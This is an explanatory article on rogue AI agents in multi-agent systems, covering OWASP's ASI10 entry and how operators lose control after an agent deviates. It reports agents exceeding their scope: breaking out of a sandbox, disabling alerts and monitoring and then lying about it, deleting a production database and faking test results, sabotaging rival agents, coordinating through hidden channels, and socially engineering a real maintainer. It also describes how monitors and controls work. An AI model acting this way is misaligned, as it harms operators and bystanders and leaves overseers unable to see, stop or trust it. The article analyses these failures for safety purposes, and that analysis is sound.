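# Rogue AI agents in multi-agent systems: how control over behaviour is lost after an agent deviates

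## AI agents, multi-agent systems and the permissions they work under

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a payment system. An agent asked to find out why a website is slow will read log files, try a change, measure the effect and try again, sometimes for hours, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. Two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another form a multi-agent system. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agents and is accountable for them.

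Operators give agents access to files, accounts and money because the work requires it. An agent becomes rogue when it keeps acting outside its purpose or its permissions while it still has that access and the trust that comes with it. The people responsible then need to see and judge what it is doing, stop it and undo the effects. How hard that is depends a good deal on ordinary engineering choices about what the agent reads, what it can write to and whose password it uses.

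### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that change during training but not during ordinary use. The model cannot open a file or send an email by itself, so a surrounding program, called the scaffold or harness, does that for it. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, describes the scaffold in its reference page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the part that gives the model its tools and manages the loop it runs in.

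The scaffold starts the loop by sending the model its instructions, the task and a list of available tools. The model writes a request, for instance to list the files in a folder. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next request. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or on tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write).

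The text that builds up in this way is the agent's context. A session is one run of an agent, with its own task and context, and a trace is the ordered record of the actions taken. When one session cannot finish a job, it may pass the unfinished work and its history to another session or another agent, which is called a handoff.

The model computes each step from both its weights and its context, so its behaviour can change a great deal during a session while the weights stay fixed. The context can include the operator's instructions, web pages, error messages and notes from other agents. All of it reaches the model as text, and the model has to distinguish the lines that are orders from those that are only information.

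*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to the paper, agents differ only in their context, scaffolding and underlying model, and agents that share all three also share much of their behaviour. In one trial, 30 agents started at the same time to build a game, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name.

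Another of the experiments shows how much context can change an agent's behaviour within a session, without any retraining. Anthropic had three copies of the same model translate one program, each into a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. The sessions began as routine programming, but within the four hours of a run, agents were disabling one another's accounts and writing scripts that killed competing processes. In many of the runs that ended peacefully, the agents then deleted their malicious code and left written apologies.

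The weights still mattered. Of 120 runs with the model Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic built the setting to produce a conflict, after seeing something similar in real use, so these figures don't show how often ordinary sessions end in these ways.

### How operators arrange agents

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. It counts a system as multi-agent if it has at least two participants that can be addressed separately and whose outputs can affect one another. The number of models does not matter, so a thousand sessions of one model can count as a thousand participants. A single agent that plans, criticises and checks its own work in fixed steps is still one participant.

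In the most familiar arrangement, an agent called an orchestrator splits up a task and assigns the parts to other agents. By early 2026 this was an ordinary product feature. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a setting in Anthropic's programming tool that lets a lead agent delegate research, debugging and building to teammates working in parallel. The teammates may be interchangeable, or specialists with their own roles and often their own tools.

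Agents can work as peers, without a lead agent. The AI Village project gives several agents a shared goal, separate virtual computers, memory files and a group chat, and observes what they do. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a shared forum for coordination. The agents built their own tools and began to specialise. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the 266 were outside the parts of the code that the independent agents had been told to search. Within those parts, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, which gives operators a decent reason to use agents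 that communicate with each other.

How an operator organises a group of agents may affect their work less than one would expect. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game, it told some to form their own teams, gave others prescribed roles and put others under a "CEO" agent. The games were bad in every case, and the instructions made little difference compared with the generation of the model. Older models made many conflicting changes that never entered the shared code. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflict mostly by keeping to their own files, and only Sonnet 5 shared files heavily and still got most of its changes accepted.

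Agents that work for different people can also interact. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) simulated users who each had their own agent, which shared a resource with other users' agents, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse than when one agent served everybody.

Operators start some agents as independent runs, but the agents can still interact through infrastructure they share. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes two cases that became public in August 2026. In both, the operator had presumably not planned any connection between the agents. Agents at OpenAI used filenames in an internal package manager, a store of software components, as a message board. Copies of Mythos 5 under test at the UK AI Security Institute coordinated through public code repositories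 and used accounts that other copies had created.

### How agents affect one another

The definition Yang and colleagues use lists four routes: messages, shared state, collective decisions and delegated actions. Messages are the simplest. One agent sends text to another, and the text becomes part of the recipient's context and can influence every later step of that session.

Shared state consists of the files, memories, caches and databases that one agent can write and another can read. It differs from a message mainly in how long it lasts and who reads it. A note that an agent writes on Monday can enter the context of a session that starts on Thursday, after the original session has closed. The agent that reads the note may have no way to tell who wrote it or why.

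Several agents' outputs can be combined into one decision by a vote, a debate or a judge that picks a winner. Agreement among agents can look like stronger evidence than it is, because agents that share a model or a source tend to make the same mistake. Groups of agents can also fail to pool what their members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, while groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

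Delegated authority lets an agent cause actions it could not take itself. Particular agents hold permissions, credentials and budgets, and Yang and colleagues point out that security depends both on an agent and on the authority that can be reached through it. An agent without access to a bank account can still move money if an agent with access acts on what the first agent tells it.

### How operators limit agents

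Instructions are the easiest limit to set. The operator writes into the context what the agent should do and what it must leave alone, but these limits hold only as far as the model follows them. Credentials limit the agent whatever the model writes, because a database or a bank rejects any request that arrives without the right key. Operators can therefore restrict an agent fairly firmly by giving it only a few keys, each with narrow access.

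A permission check allows or blocks a single action before it happens. A sandbox is an isolated computer from which the agent can reach only what the operator has connected. Logs record what happened so that someone can reconstruct it later, but they don't prevent anything on their own.

Human approval makes the agent wait for a person. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, covers both operators who approve steps while the agent works and operators who write approval rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. If the scaffold holds an action until someone clicks, the model cannot skip the wait, but a rule in the prompt works only if the model asks for approval.

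Operators usually combine these limits. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment with 1,000 agents, each in its own sandbox without internet access. A single gateway connected the sandboxes to the model, a shared code store and a shared database. A classifier, which sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all of the team's actions offline. By design, the agents could still communicate through the database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work.

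### One invoice, three agents

Suppose a company receives an invoice for €4,200 from a packaging supplier. An intake agent reads the accounts mailbox and enters the supplier's name, the amount and the bank details as a row in a payments table. A checking agent compares the row with the purchase order and the delivery note and marks it as approved. A payment agent looks for approved rows and sends the money. The agents' permissions might be limited as follows.

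| Limit | Intake agent | Checking agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Record invoices, never reply to suppliers | Approve only if order, delivery and invoice agree | Pay approved invoices on the due date |
| Credentials | Read the mailbox, add rows to the table | Read orders and deliveries, change a row's status | Read the table, make transfers from one account |
| Check on each action | Block attachments that contain programs | Block approvals without an order number | Block transfers to accounts missing from the supplier register |
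| Isolated environment | Mailbox and table only | Company records and table only | Table, supplier register and bank only |
| Log | Emails opened, rows added | Records compared, reason for the decision | Each transfer and the row behind it |
| Human approval | None | When the figures disagree | For transfers above €5,000 |

The payments table is shared state, and each status change is a handoff. The checking agent reads the row but not the email, and the payment agent receives the approval without the reasoning behind it. The checking agent has no bank credentials, but its approval triggers the payment, so it exercises authority that the operator gave to another agent.

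This invoice matches its order, goes to a registered account and stays under €5,000, so the company pays it without anyone looking at it. The system is designed to do this, and the result is usually good. But each check covers only one action by one agent, and someone has to combine three logs to trace the payment from the email to the bank. Yang and colleagues make the more general point that an observer with a local view can miss behaviour that spans several agents, their shared state or a long trace.

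### The scale of agent use at the end of 2026

METR measures agents' ability by their time horizon. It estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a set, mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent takes. According to METR, agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

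Shorter horizons deserve some caution too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation he tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a model measured at 16 hours could have a true horizon of anywhere from about 7 to 37 hours.

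Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two strongest models on Epoch's own index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Teams of agents have grown along with their tasks. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under a researcher's direction. The 1,000 agents that Martin describes, one lead and 999 helpers, reproduced the result in 28.7 hours with no researcher directing them. Anthropic gave them a head start with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first proof, and Martin calls the run a toy experiment.

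During the run, the harness sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining. A person approving commands one at a time could not have kept up with the agents. If every agent worked throughout, the run took about 28,700 agent-hours, equal to more than three years of continuous activity by one agent, in a little over a day.

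## What counts as deviation from an agent's intended function

An operator can judge an agent's conduct against the wording of its instructions, its permissions, the job it was built for, or what would actually benefit the operator. The verdict often depends on which standard the operator uses. The best-known definition of a rogue agent comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks.

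### OWASP's definition, clause by clause

OWASP (2025) lists Rogue Agents as ASI10, the last entry in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The entry covers "malicious or compromised AI agents" that "deviate from their intended function or authorized scope" and act "harmfully, deceptively, or parasitically" in "multi-agent or human-agent ecosystems". This wording is quoted from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author sat on the list's review board.

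Read strictly, the opening words cover only agents that someone built to do harm or later corrupted. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) follows this reading and reserves ASI10 for agents whose configuration, system prompt or policy is inherently malicious or completely subverted.

OWASP has also described rogue agents more loosely. Its one-line summary, which appears in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, refers to "compromised or misaligned agents". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post that launched the list, gives the "Replit meltdown" as its example of ASI10. In that incident a coding agent deleted a live database with no attacker involved, so the example doesn't fit the opening words of OWASP's definition. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides, adds behavioural drift to the causes,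 alongside repeated injections (instructions that an attacker plants in what the agent reads) and compromised components. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) likewise allows for "compromise or internal drift".

Drift is a gradual change in what the agent is working towards. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of risks in one family of agents, explains how it can happen without outside interference. In a long session, the software compresses the context to make room and may drop an instruction. The agent then makes a wrong assumption, and its later plans, notes and tool calls build on that assumption.

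Failures without an attacker are common enough that a definition of deviation should cover them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events. In 92 of them, a system failed without an attacker, and 87 of these failures did real harm. Another 110 were attacks or attempted attacks seen in actual use, of which 92 did real harm. Accidents therefore account for nearly as many of the harmful cases as attacks do, although public disclosures cannot show how often agents fail. In 2024, the security company Trend Micro had already divided rogue AI into accidental, subverted and malicious cases. Its accidental cases included an internal help chatbot that revealed individual salaries when employees asked about career development.

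A definition that requires harm would also exclude behaviour an operator would want to know about, such as an agent breaking out of its sandbox. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the chat service it uses, but the contest rules asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published on GitHub. Other contestants used its method in a series of record entries, so the immediate effect on outsiders was, if anything, beneficial.

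"Parasitically" presumably refers to an agent that exploits the resources or trust of the system around it, for example by spending a company's computing budget on something else. The phrase about ecosystems excludes very little, because nearly every agent works with people or other agents. It does highlight the role of trust, since people and other agents act on a rogue agent's output because it still looks like a colleague's.

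Under OWASP's definition, deviation is behaviour outside an agent's intended function or authorised scope, whatever caused it. An agent becomes rogue, in the sense given earlier, only if the deviation continues. An agent that takes one wrong step, reports it and stops has deviated without becoming rogue. This condition also helps to separate ASI10 from neighbouring entries on the list, such as goal hijack, because Snyk's *Rogue agents* describes ASI10 as covering what happens after the drift begins, not the intrusion that may have started it.

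### Instruction, scope, function and interest

The literal instruction is what the operator wrote. The authorised scope is the actions, data and systems the operator has permitted for the agent's task. The intended function is what the operator wants the agent to accomplish, including any unstated limits. The operator's real interest is whatever would serve the operator best overall. The invoice system described earlier shows how these four can differ.

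| Standard the agent breaks | What happens | Standards the agent still meets |
|---|---|---|
| Literal instruction | The payment agent has orders to pay on the due date. The date is a bank holiday, so it pays a day early. | Scope, function, interest |
| Authorised scope | A typing error in the supplier register blocks a payment. The payment agent finds a password in a shared folder, corrects the register and pays. | Instruction, function and, this time, interest |
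| Intended function | A manager tells the checking agent to clear its queue by Friday. It rejects every open invoice. | Instruction, scope |
| Real interest | The payment agent pays a supplier on time, although the company needed the cash for wages. | Instruction, scope, function |

Only the password and the mass rejection are deviations. Paying early is the kind of judgement that makes an agent useful, and the cash shortage is a failure of the company's planning.

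The definition leaves out the operator's real interest, even though the arrangement exists to serve it, because an agent that acts on its own view of that interest also decides when the operator's limits apply. The agent that corrected the register paid the right supplier the right amount, but it also overrode the one record that was supposed to restrain it. The company could not have told from the payment alone whether the next correction would be as harmless.

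An agent's authorised scope is narrower than what its credentials allow. Snyk distinguishes what an agent can do from what it should be doing, and notes that most security tools check only permissions. An agent whose task covers a single folder may have access to every document in a company because nobody set up narrower credentials.

Unstated limits are harder to judge, because an operator can always come up with one after something has gone wrong. A fair test is whether the limit already existed in written instructions, earlier approvals or the ordinary practice of the job. For example, any competent bookkeeper knows that clearing a queue of invoices does not mean rejecting them all. Someone still has to decide whether the agent crossed such a limit. When OpenAI's monitoring stops an agent's work, OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers to have the responsible person compare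 the agent's actions with the intended work.

### Error, misuse, refusal, reward hacking and scheming

An intake agent that reads €4,200 as €42,000 has made an ordinary error, because it was still doing its job within its permissions. Trend Micro similarly left hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as true, out of its accidental category because they are always possible with such models.

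A mistaken belief can still take an agent outside its scope. Anthropic reported four incidents in cybersecurity test environments built by an outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Actions that suited the exercise could therefore reach real systems without authorisation. This counts as deviation, even though the people who set up the test caused it. Whether the agent also became rogue depends on what it did once the evidence contradicted what it had been told.

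Misuse begins with a person's request. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) separates malicious requests, which have aims such as stealing data, from abusive ones, which use an agent for a purpose its operator never gave it, sometimes through tool calls that are each permitted. For example, an employee might get the payment agent to pay his garage bill by presenting it as a delivery charge. The agent has left its intended function, but the employee is steering it, so the company can stop the misuse by dealing with him. The paper also identifies requests that are merely out of scope, such as asking the invoice agent for holiday advice. Such a request is not an attack, and the agent behaves well if it politely declines.

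An agent that refuses a legitimate order departs from its literal instruction, but the company stays in control if the agent refuses openly, even if the refusal is mistaken. For example, a payment agent might decline to pay a supplier whose bank details changed overnight. If it reports this, a person can look at the bank details and decide. The case is different if the agent marks the invoice as paid without paying it, or freezes the supplier's account on its own initiative.

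Reward hacking means earning the score without doing the task. If a company rates its invoice-checking agent by invoices processed per hour, the agent may approve them without opening the delivery notes. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* and Zealynx's *OWASP ASI10 Explained* both list reward hacking as a form of rogue behaviour, and by the standards above it is a deviation from intended function. Reward hacking doesn't require secrecy. The agent is pursuing a score the operator chose, and it may describe its shortcut openly in its trace.

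Deliberate scheming is a much stronger charge. A scheming agent pursues an aim that its operator would reject, and hides that aim so that it can keep pursuing it. A false statement alone does not establish this. OWASP's longer guide to agentic threats describes an agent that falsely claimed to have a vision impairment so that a person it hired would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. The agent lied to finish its assigned task. To show scheming, an investigator would need evidence of a hidden aim that persisted across different tasks or steps. Sotiropoulos heads his slide on deceptive behaviour "not a Terminator Movie", which seems about right for most known cases.

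### One bad session or a tendency of the model

Some researchers apply the word "rogue" to actions rather than agents. *Sapien* (2026) defines rogue actions as inappropriate tool calls that diverge from the user's intent, with or without an adversary. In one of its examples, a web-browsing agent searched for something, got a "not found" message, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. Under this definition, one can classify the emails as rogue actions without predicting the model's later behaviour.

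An agent can go rogue in one session even though its model rarely behaves that way. Anthropic's competing programming agents, described earlier, turned on one another while their weights stayed fixed. Much of what drove them was in their context, which a new session would not contain.

A lasting disposition is a tendency that reappears in fresh sessions. Researchers can find one by repeating the situation many times and counting how often the behaviour occurs, ideally with other models for comparison. OpenAI's contest case offers a little evidence of this sort. OpenAI says earlier models stopped at the limits of the sandbox and returned to the user, while the new one often kept trying. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training for this ability kept a model within bounds for longer. Short tests will miss a tendency that appears only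 after many hours.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's disclosure but objected to treating such episodes as practical incidents to reduce. In his view, a model that gets around its restrictions whenever it can, to finish a task in a way the user obviously doesn't want, may be fundamentally misaligned. The comparison with earlier models supports his view that the behaviour reflects a disposition, but OpenAI gave no rate, so outsiders cannot tell how strong that disposition was.

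### Four hard cases

PointGuard AI relays an example in which an agent told to minimise costs deletes a company's production backups because that is the most effective way to save money. The agent has followed its instruction and, we can suppose, has permission to delete files. No one specified that the backups should be kept. The agent has still departed from its intended function, since a company that asks for cheaper storage expects to remain able to recover its data. The verdict would change if the details were different. If the files were labelled as obsolete duplicates, the deletion was an honest error. If a manager approved a list of files without reading it, the agent had authority and the approval was at fault. The deletion looks the same in every version, so an investigator has to read the trace from before it.

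Scope is less ambiguous in the Replit incident of July 2025. In Kumar and colleagues' summary, a coding agent reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, after repeated instructions to change nothing. The agent's credentials allowed a deletion that was outside its authorised scope. Sotiropoulos adds that the agent had invented a maintenance task for itself and gave misleading answers afterwards. According to OWASP's threat guide, the agent hallucinated a database, and false test results hid the failure.

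The guide oddly lists the case under supply-chain attacks and attributes it to weak separation between test and production systems, tools that ran without a sandbox and prompts that nobody validated. OWASP has therefore described the same event as a rogue agent in one document and as poor engineering in another, and both descriptions can be true. The false test results may matter more to the operator than the deletion, because a person who trusts the results has no reason to start repairs.

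Whether OpenAI's two monitoring cases count as deviation depends on how broadly a routine instruction applies. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier received an instruction not to send messages while it searched the chat history, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts too. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new system removed its monitoring so that the result would match a reference version. The agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

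According to OpenAI, both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, so they are unlikely to have simply overlooked them. They may still have sincerely misread their permissions, at least for the alerts. OpenAI suggested "benign" over-persistence as one possibility but said it had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, both agents exceeded their authorised scope, because permission to stay quiet during a search, or to copy a reference version, does not extend to a control that monitors the agent itself.

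The most difficult case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026. The technical report, which Willison quotes on his blog, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In the most serious, Anthropic's Mythos 5 made a GitHub account and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

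AISI had misconfigured the challenges so that they had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more drastic ideas. The testers also had not forbidden social engineering, the manipulation of people to gain access. "Previously, it was not clear that such instructions were necessary," the institute said in a statement reported by Cyber Daily. Neither the literal instructions nor the technical limits ruled out the models' actions. But permission to attack a test system hardly extends to attacking a stranger, and AISI itself called the actions unsanctioned.

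The agent's knowledge is harder to establish. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real". The agent then apparently treated the developers as part of the exercise. These judgements are hard to reconcile, since the real GitHub hosts many projects that real people maintain.

### Does deviation require intent or knowledge?

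Ordinary usage tends to define a rogue agent by its intent. Entrepreneur's *Your AI Agents Can Go Rogue Without You Knowing* contrasts the loose use of "rogue AI" with a rogue agent "in the true sense", which would have malicious intent from the start. Trend Micro also found intent particularly useful for understanding its categories. This makes some sense, because people treat a colleague who steals money differently from one who loses it.

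The AISI case shows why intent would work poorly as a condition for deviation. Investigators had the agent's written reasoning, but the institute still could not be certain when the agent understood its actions were real, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. If an operator had to settle that question before calling the conduct a deviation, the agent would keep emailing the maintainer in the meantime.

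Whether an agent knows what it is doing is little better as a test of deviation. An agent that believes a website is real but its users are part of a test understands only part of what it is doing, and it is hard to say whether it knows that it is attacking strangers. The maintainer faced the same malicious code whether or not the agent knew.

Software without anything resembling intent can also deviate from its intended function and do great damage. Snyk compares rogue agents to Knight Capital's trading system, which in 2012 began running dormant code from 2003 after a faulty update. Every trade was valid and there was no attacker, but the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. The traders had to stop the system regardless of the cause.

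The agent's intent and knowledge affect what the operator does next. If the agent misread an instruction, clearer wording may be enough. If it understood the limit and ignored it, that calls for tighter permissions and perhaps another model. Evidence of a hidden aim would also cast doubt on the agent's earlier work. The operator can investigate these causes after establishing that the agent acted outside its function or scope.

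### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Critics of the word "rogue" reasonably object that it suggests a wilful agent and draws attention away from the people who gave the agent a vague task, powerful credentials and no supervision. The AISI case, which involved faulty challenges, open internet access and missing rules, fits this objection rather well. Constellation Research concluded that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own, but that people can easily set them up to attack. The institute called the behaviour "unsanctioned", while the headline material above Dunton (2026), *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, said that the models "went rogue". Kumar and colleagues describe agent failures as system failures, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority.

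"Rogue" can describe an agent's conduct without assigning blame, much as "runaway" does for a train. People on the line need to know about a runaway train whether the driver was careless or the brake was bad. Zealynx's reading of ASI10 doesn't require malice, since it includes "helpful" autonomy that quietly exceeds the agent's authority. If "rogue" is defined by continued deviation, calling an agent rogue means that it needs to be stopped, but leaves open who is responsible. That will be a person or an organisation, because an agent cannot pay compensation or lose its licence.

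This reply works only if the agent had a scope to exceed. Suppose a company tells an agent to "sort out the suppliers", gives it every password and later objects that it cancelled some contracts. If nothing in the instructions, past practice or ordinary business sense ruled that out, the company is complaining about its own instruction, and calling the agent rogue would be an excuse. By contrast, the Replit agent had orders to change nothing, and AISI's agent targeted a stranger's project. Both operators had made serious mistakes, but each agent still crossed a limit.

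## Why losing control afterwards is a different problem from the initial compromise

After an incident, an operator has to find out what made the agent deviate and also regain control of it, and these tasks require different information. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) deals only with finding the cause. It traces an attack back to a "compromise entry point", the place where malicious data entered the program, and identifies that place by function call, source file and line number. A developer could fix that line within hours and still not know which files the agent has since copied, whether it is still running, or what it wrote into a database that other agents read.

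The initial compromise is an outside event that starts a deviation, such as a planted instruction or a tampered component. Behavioural governance is the operator's ability to see what agents do, judge whether it is within their scope, stop them and undo the effects. An operator can keep this ability through a compromise, for example by noticing a hijacked agent within a minute and shutting it down. An operator can also lack it for months without noticing, because the agents happen to stay within their scope.

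### Seeing, judging, stopping and undoing

To see what agents do, an operator needs a record that the agents cannot alter and that reaches someone in time to act. The operator can no longer see what agents do if an agent switches off an alert, as one of OpenAI's agents did in October 2026, or if nobody reads the logs, even good ones.

Judging an agent's action means comparing it with what the agent should have been doing, and people can see a deviation clearly and still misjudge it. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, gives an example. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test, whose agents were using a software package store as an improvised message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there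 was no need to stop the test. The judgement was probably harder because agents in a cybersecurity test are expected to hack something.

An operator can lose the ability to stop an agent because the agent has copied itself or opened its own accounts. Snyk points out that an agent also becomes harder to remove as other agents and staff come to rely on its output, even if its permissions never grow. A company that has let an agent pay its suppliers for two years may have nobody left who knows how to make the payments by hand.

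Undoing an agent's actions requires a record of what changed and a sound state to return to. Suppose the checking agent in the invoice system wrongly approves some invoices over a month, and the payments table keeps only the latest status of each row. The company can switch the agent off at once, but it can't separate the bad approvals from the good ones without checking them all again.

An operator may keep some of these abilities after losing others. If it cannot tell which agent is deviating, it can still stop them all and accept the disruption. But without a record of what the agents did, it will struggle to undo their actions.

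### Where OWASP puts the cause and the aftermath

OWASP's list has separate entries for most of the ways an agent can go wrong. PointGuard AI explains that prompt injection (LLM01 in OWASP's older list for language-model applications), goal hijack (ASI01) and supply-chain tampering (ASI04) can each make an agent start to deviate, while ASI10 covers how the agent acts afterwards. The table below paraphrases the evidence that Kumar and colleagues require before they file an incident under each entry, and adds examples from the invoice system.

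| Entry | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Goal hijack | An attacker's text redirects the agent | An invoice contains a hidden order to replace the supplier's bank details |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool unsafely | The payment agent sends 400 transfers without checking the balance |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Someone or something misuses credentials or delegated authority | The checking agent uses the payment agent's bank login |
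| ASI04 Supply chain | A component is hostile or tampered with | An update to the document reader contains hostile code |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Code runs where none should | An email attachment runs as a program |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored information affects later work | A false note in memory lists a fraudster as a trusted supplier |
| ASI07 Insecure communication between agents | Someone forges, alters or intercepts a message | An outsider forges an approval |
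| ASI08 Cascading failures | A fault spreads beyond its origin | A wrong exchange rate distorts every payment and the cash forecast |
| ASI09 Human trust exploitation | A person acts on misleading agent output | A manager signs a transfer because the agent falsely reports a check |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its function or scope | The intake agent goes on replacing the bank details of other suppliers |

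One incident can belong under several entries. Kumar and colleagues assigned 964 codes to the 451 incidents within the list's scope, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 incidents received more than one. The fraud in the first row of the table and the behaviour in the last could easily be part of the same incident. Deleting the poisoned invoice would deal with the goal hijack, but the company would still have an intake agent redirecting payments.

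*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) summarises ASI10 as "rogue agent misalignment", which adds a cause to an entry that others read as being about the aftermath. Under the paper's summary, an agent that an attacker has hijacked might not count if its model is well-behaved, even while the agent empties the company's account.

The category most similar to rogue agents is ASI08, cascading failures, because it also doesn't focus on the original cause. OWASP says ASI08 covers "the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin", as quoted in Adversa AI's *Cascading failures in agentic AI*. According to Snyk, bad data spreads in a cascade while agents do their jobs correctly, whereas the trouble with a rogue agent comes from a changed understanding of its task.

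This distinction works for the clear cases. A wrong exchange rate can pass through ten obedient agents without any of them going rogue, and an agent that secretly copies files to an outsider is rogue even if no other agent reads its output. When a rogue agent misleads others, both labels apply, and arguing about which is the main one seems pointless because the operator has to stop the agent and trace the spread either way.

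### Different causes can lead to the same condition

One reason to treat the aftermath as a separate problem is that many different causes can lead to it. An attacker, a faulty component, a lost instruction or a badly designed task can each leave the operator with an agent that has valid access but is acting outside its scope.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins its account with a spreadsheet task that an agent received on 8 May, during a training run. The task depended on files stored on Google Drive, and the agent could not finish it without internet access, which it did not have. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to break through the package store to reach the internet and failed. The report has a section on "Difficult tasks without a safe exit". An investigator would have found no intruder and no entry point for malicious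 data.

The cause still affects what the agent is likely to do next. An agent working for a thief will look for whatever the thief can sell, while an agent stuck on a spreadsheet task because a file is missing will look for that file. Responders who know the cause can guess where to look, but they can and usually should suspend the agent's access before they know the cause.

### The behaviour can outlast its cause

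SecureFlag's *Rogue Agents Vulnerability in LLM* explains an example from OWASP's entry. A coding agent reads a web page that contains planted instructions, then begins to scan internal files and send data out of the company. The agent continues even after someone removes the page. It has already read the instructions, so they may still be in its context, or it may have copied them into its notes or plan.

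Stored memory can bring the behaviour back even after a restart. In a scenario from Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a faulty data feed makes servers look 3% to 8% busy when they are actually 30% to 80% busy. A planning agent cuts capacity and records the savings as a success. The company can repair the feed and restore the servers, but at the next planning cycle the agent will read its notes and propose the same cuts.

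Unlike these two hypothetical examples, OpenAI's experience in July is real, though harder to interpret. On 5 July the company took the compromised package store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of the next day it had also removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable routes. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents found another way to leave one another notes, by writing them into folder names.

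According to OpenAI, these agents had been trained while the earlier message board was available. They may have learned the habit in training, in which case repairing the package store would not have removed it. They also still had difficult tasks and good reason to want help. Closing one route did not end the behaviour, but the incident is not enough to tell whether it continued because of a learned habit or a continuing incentive.

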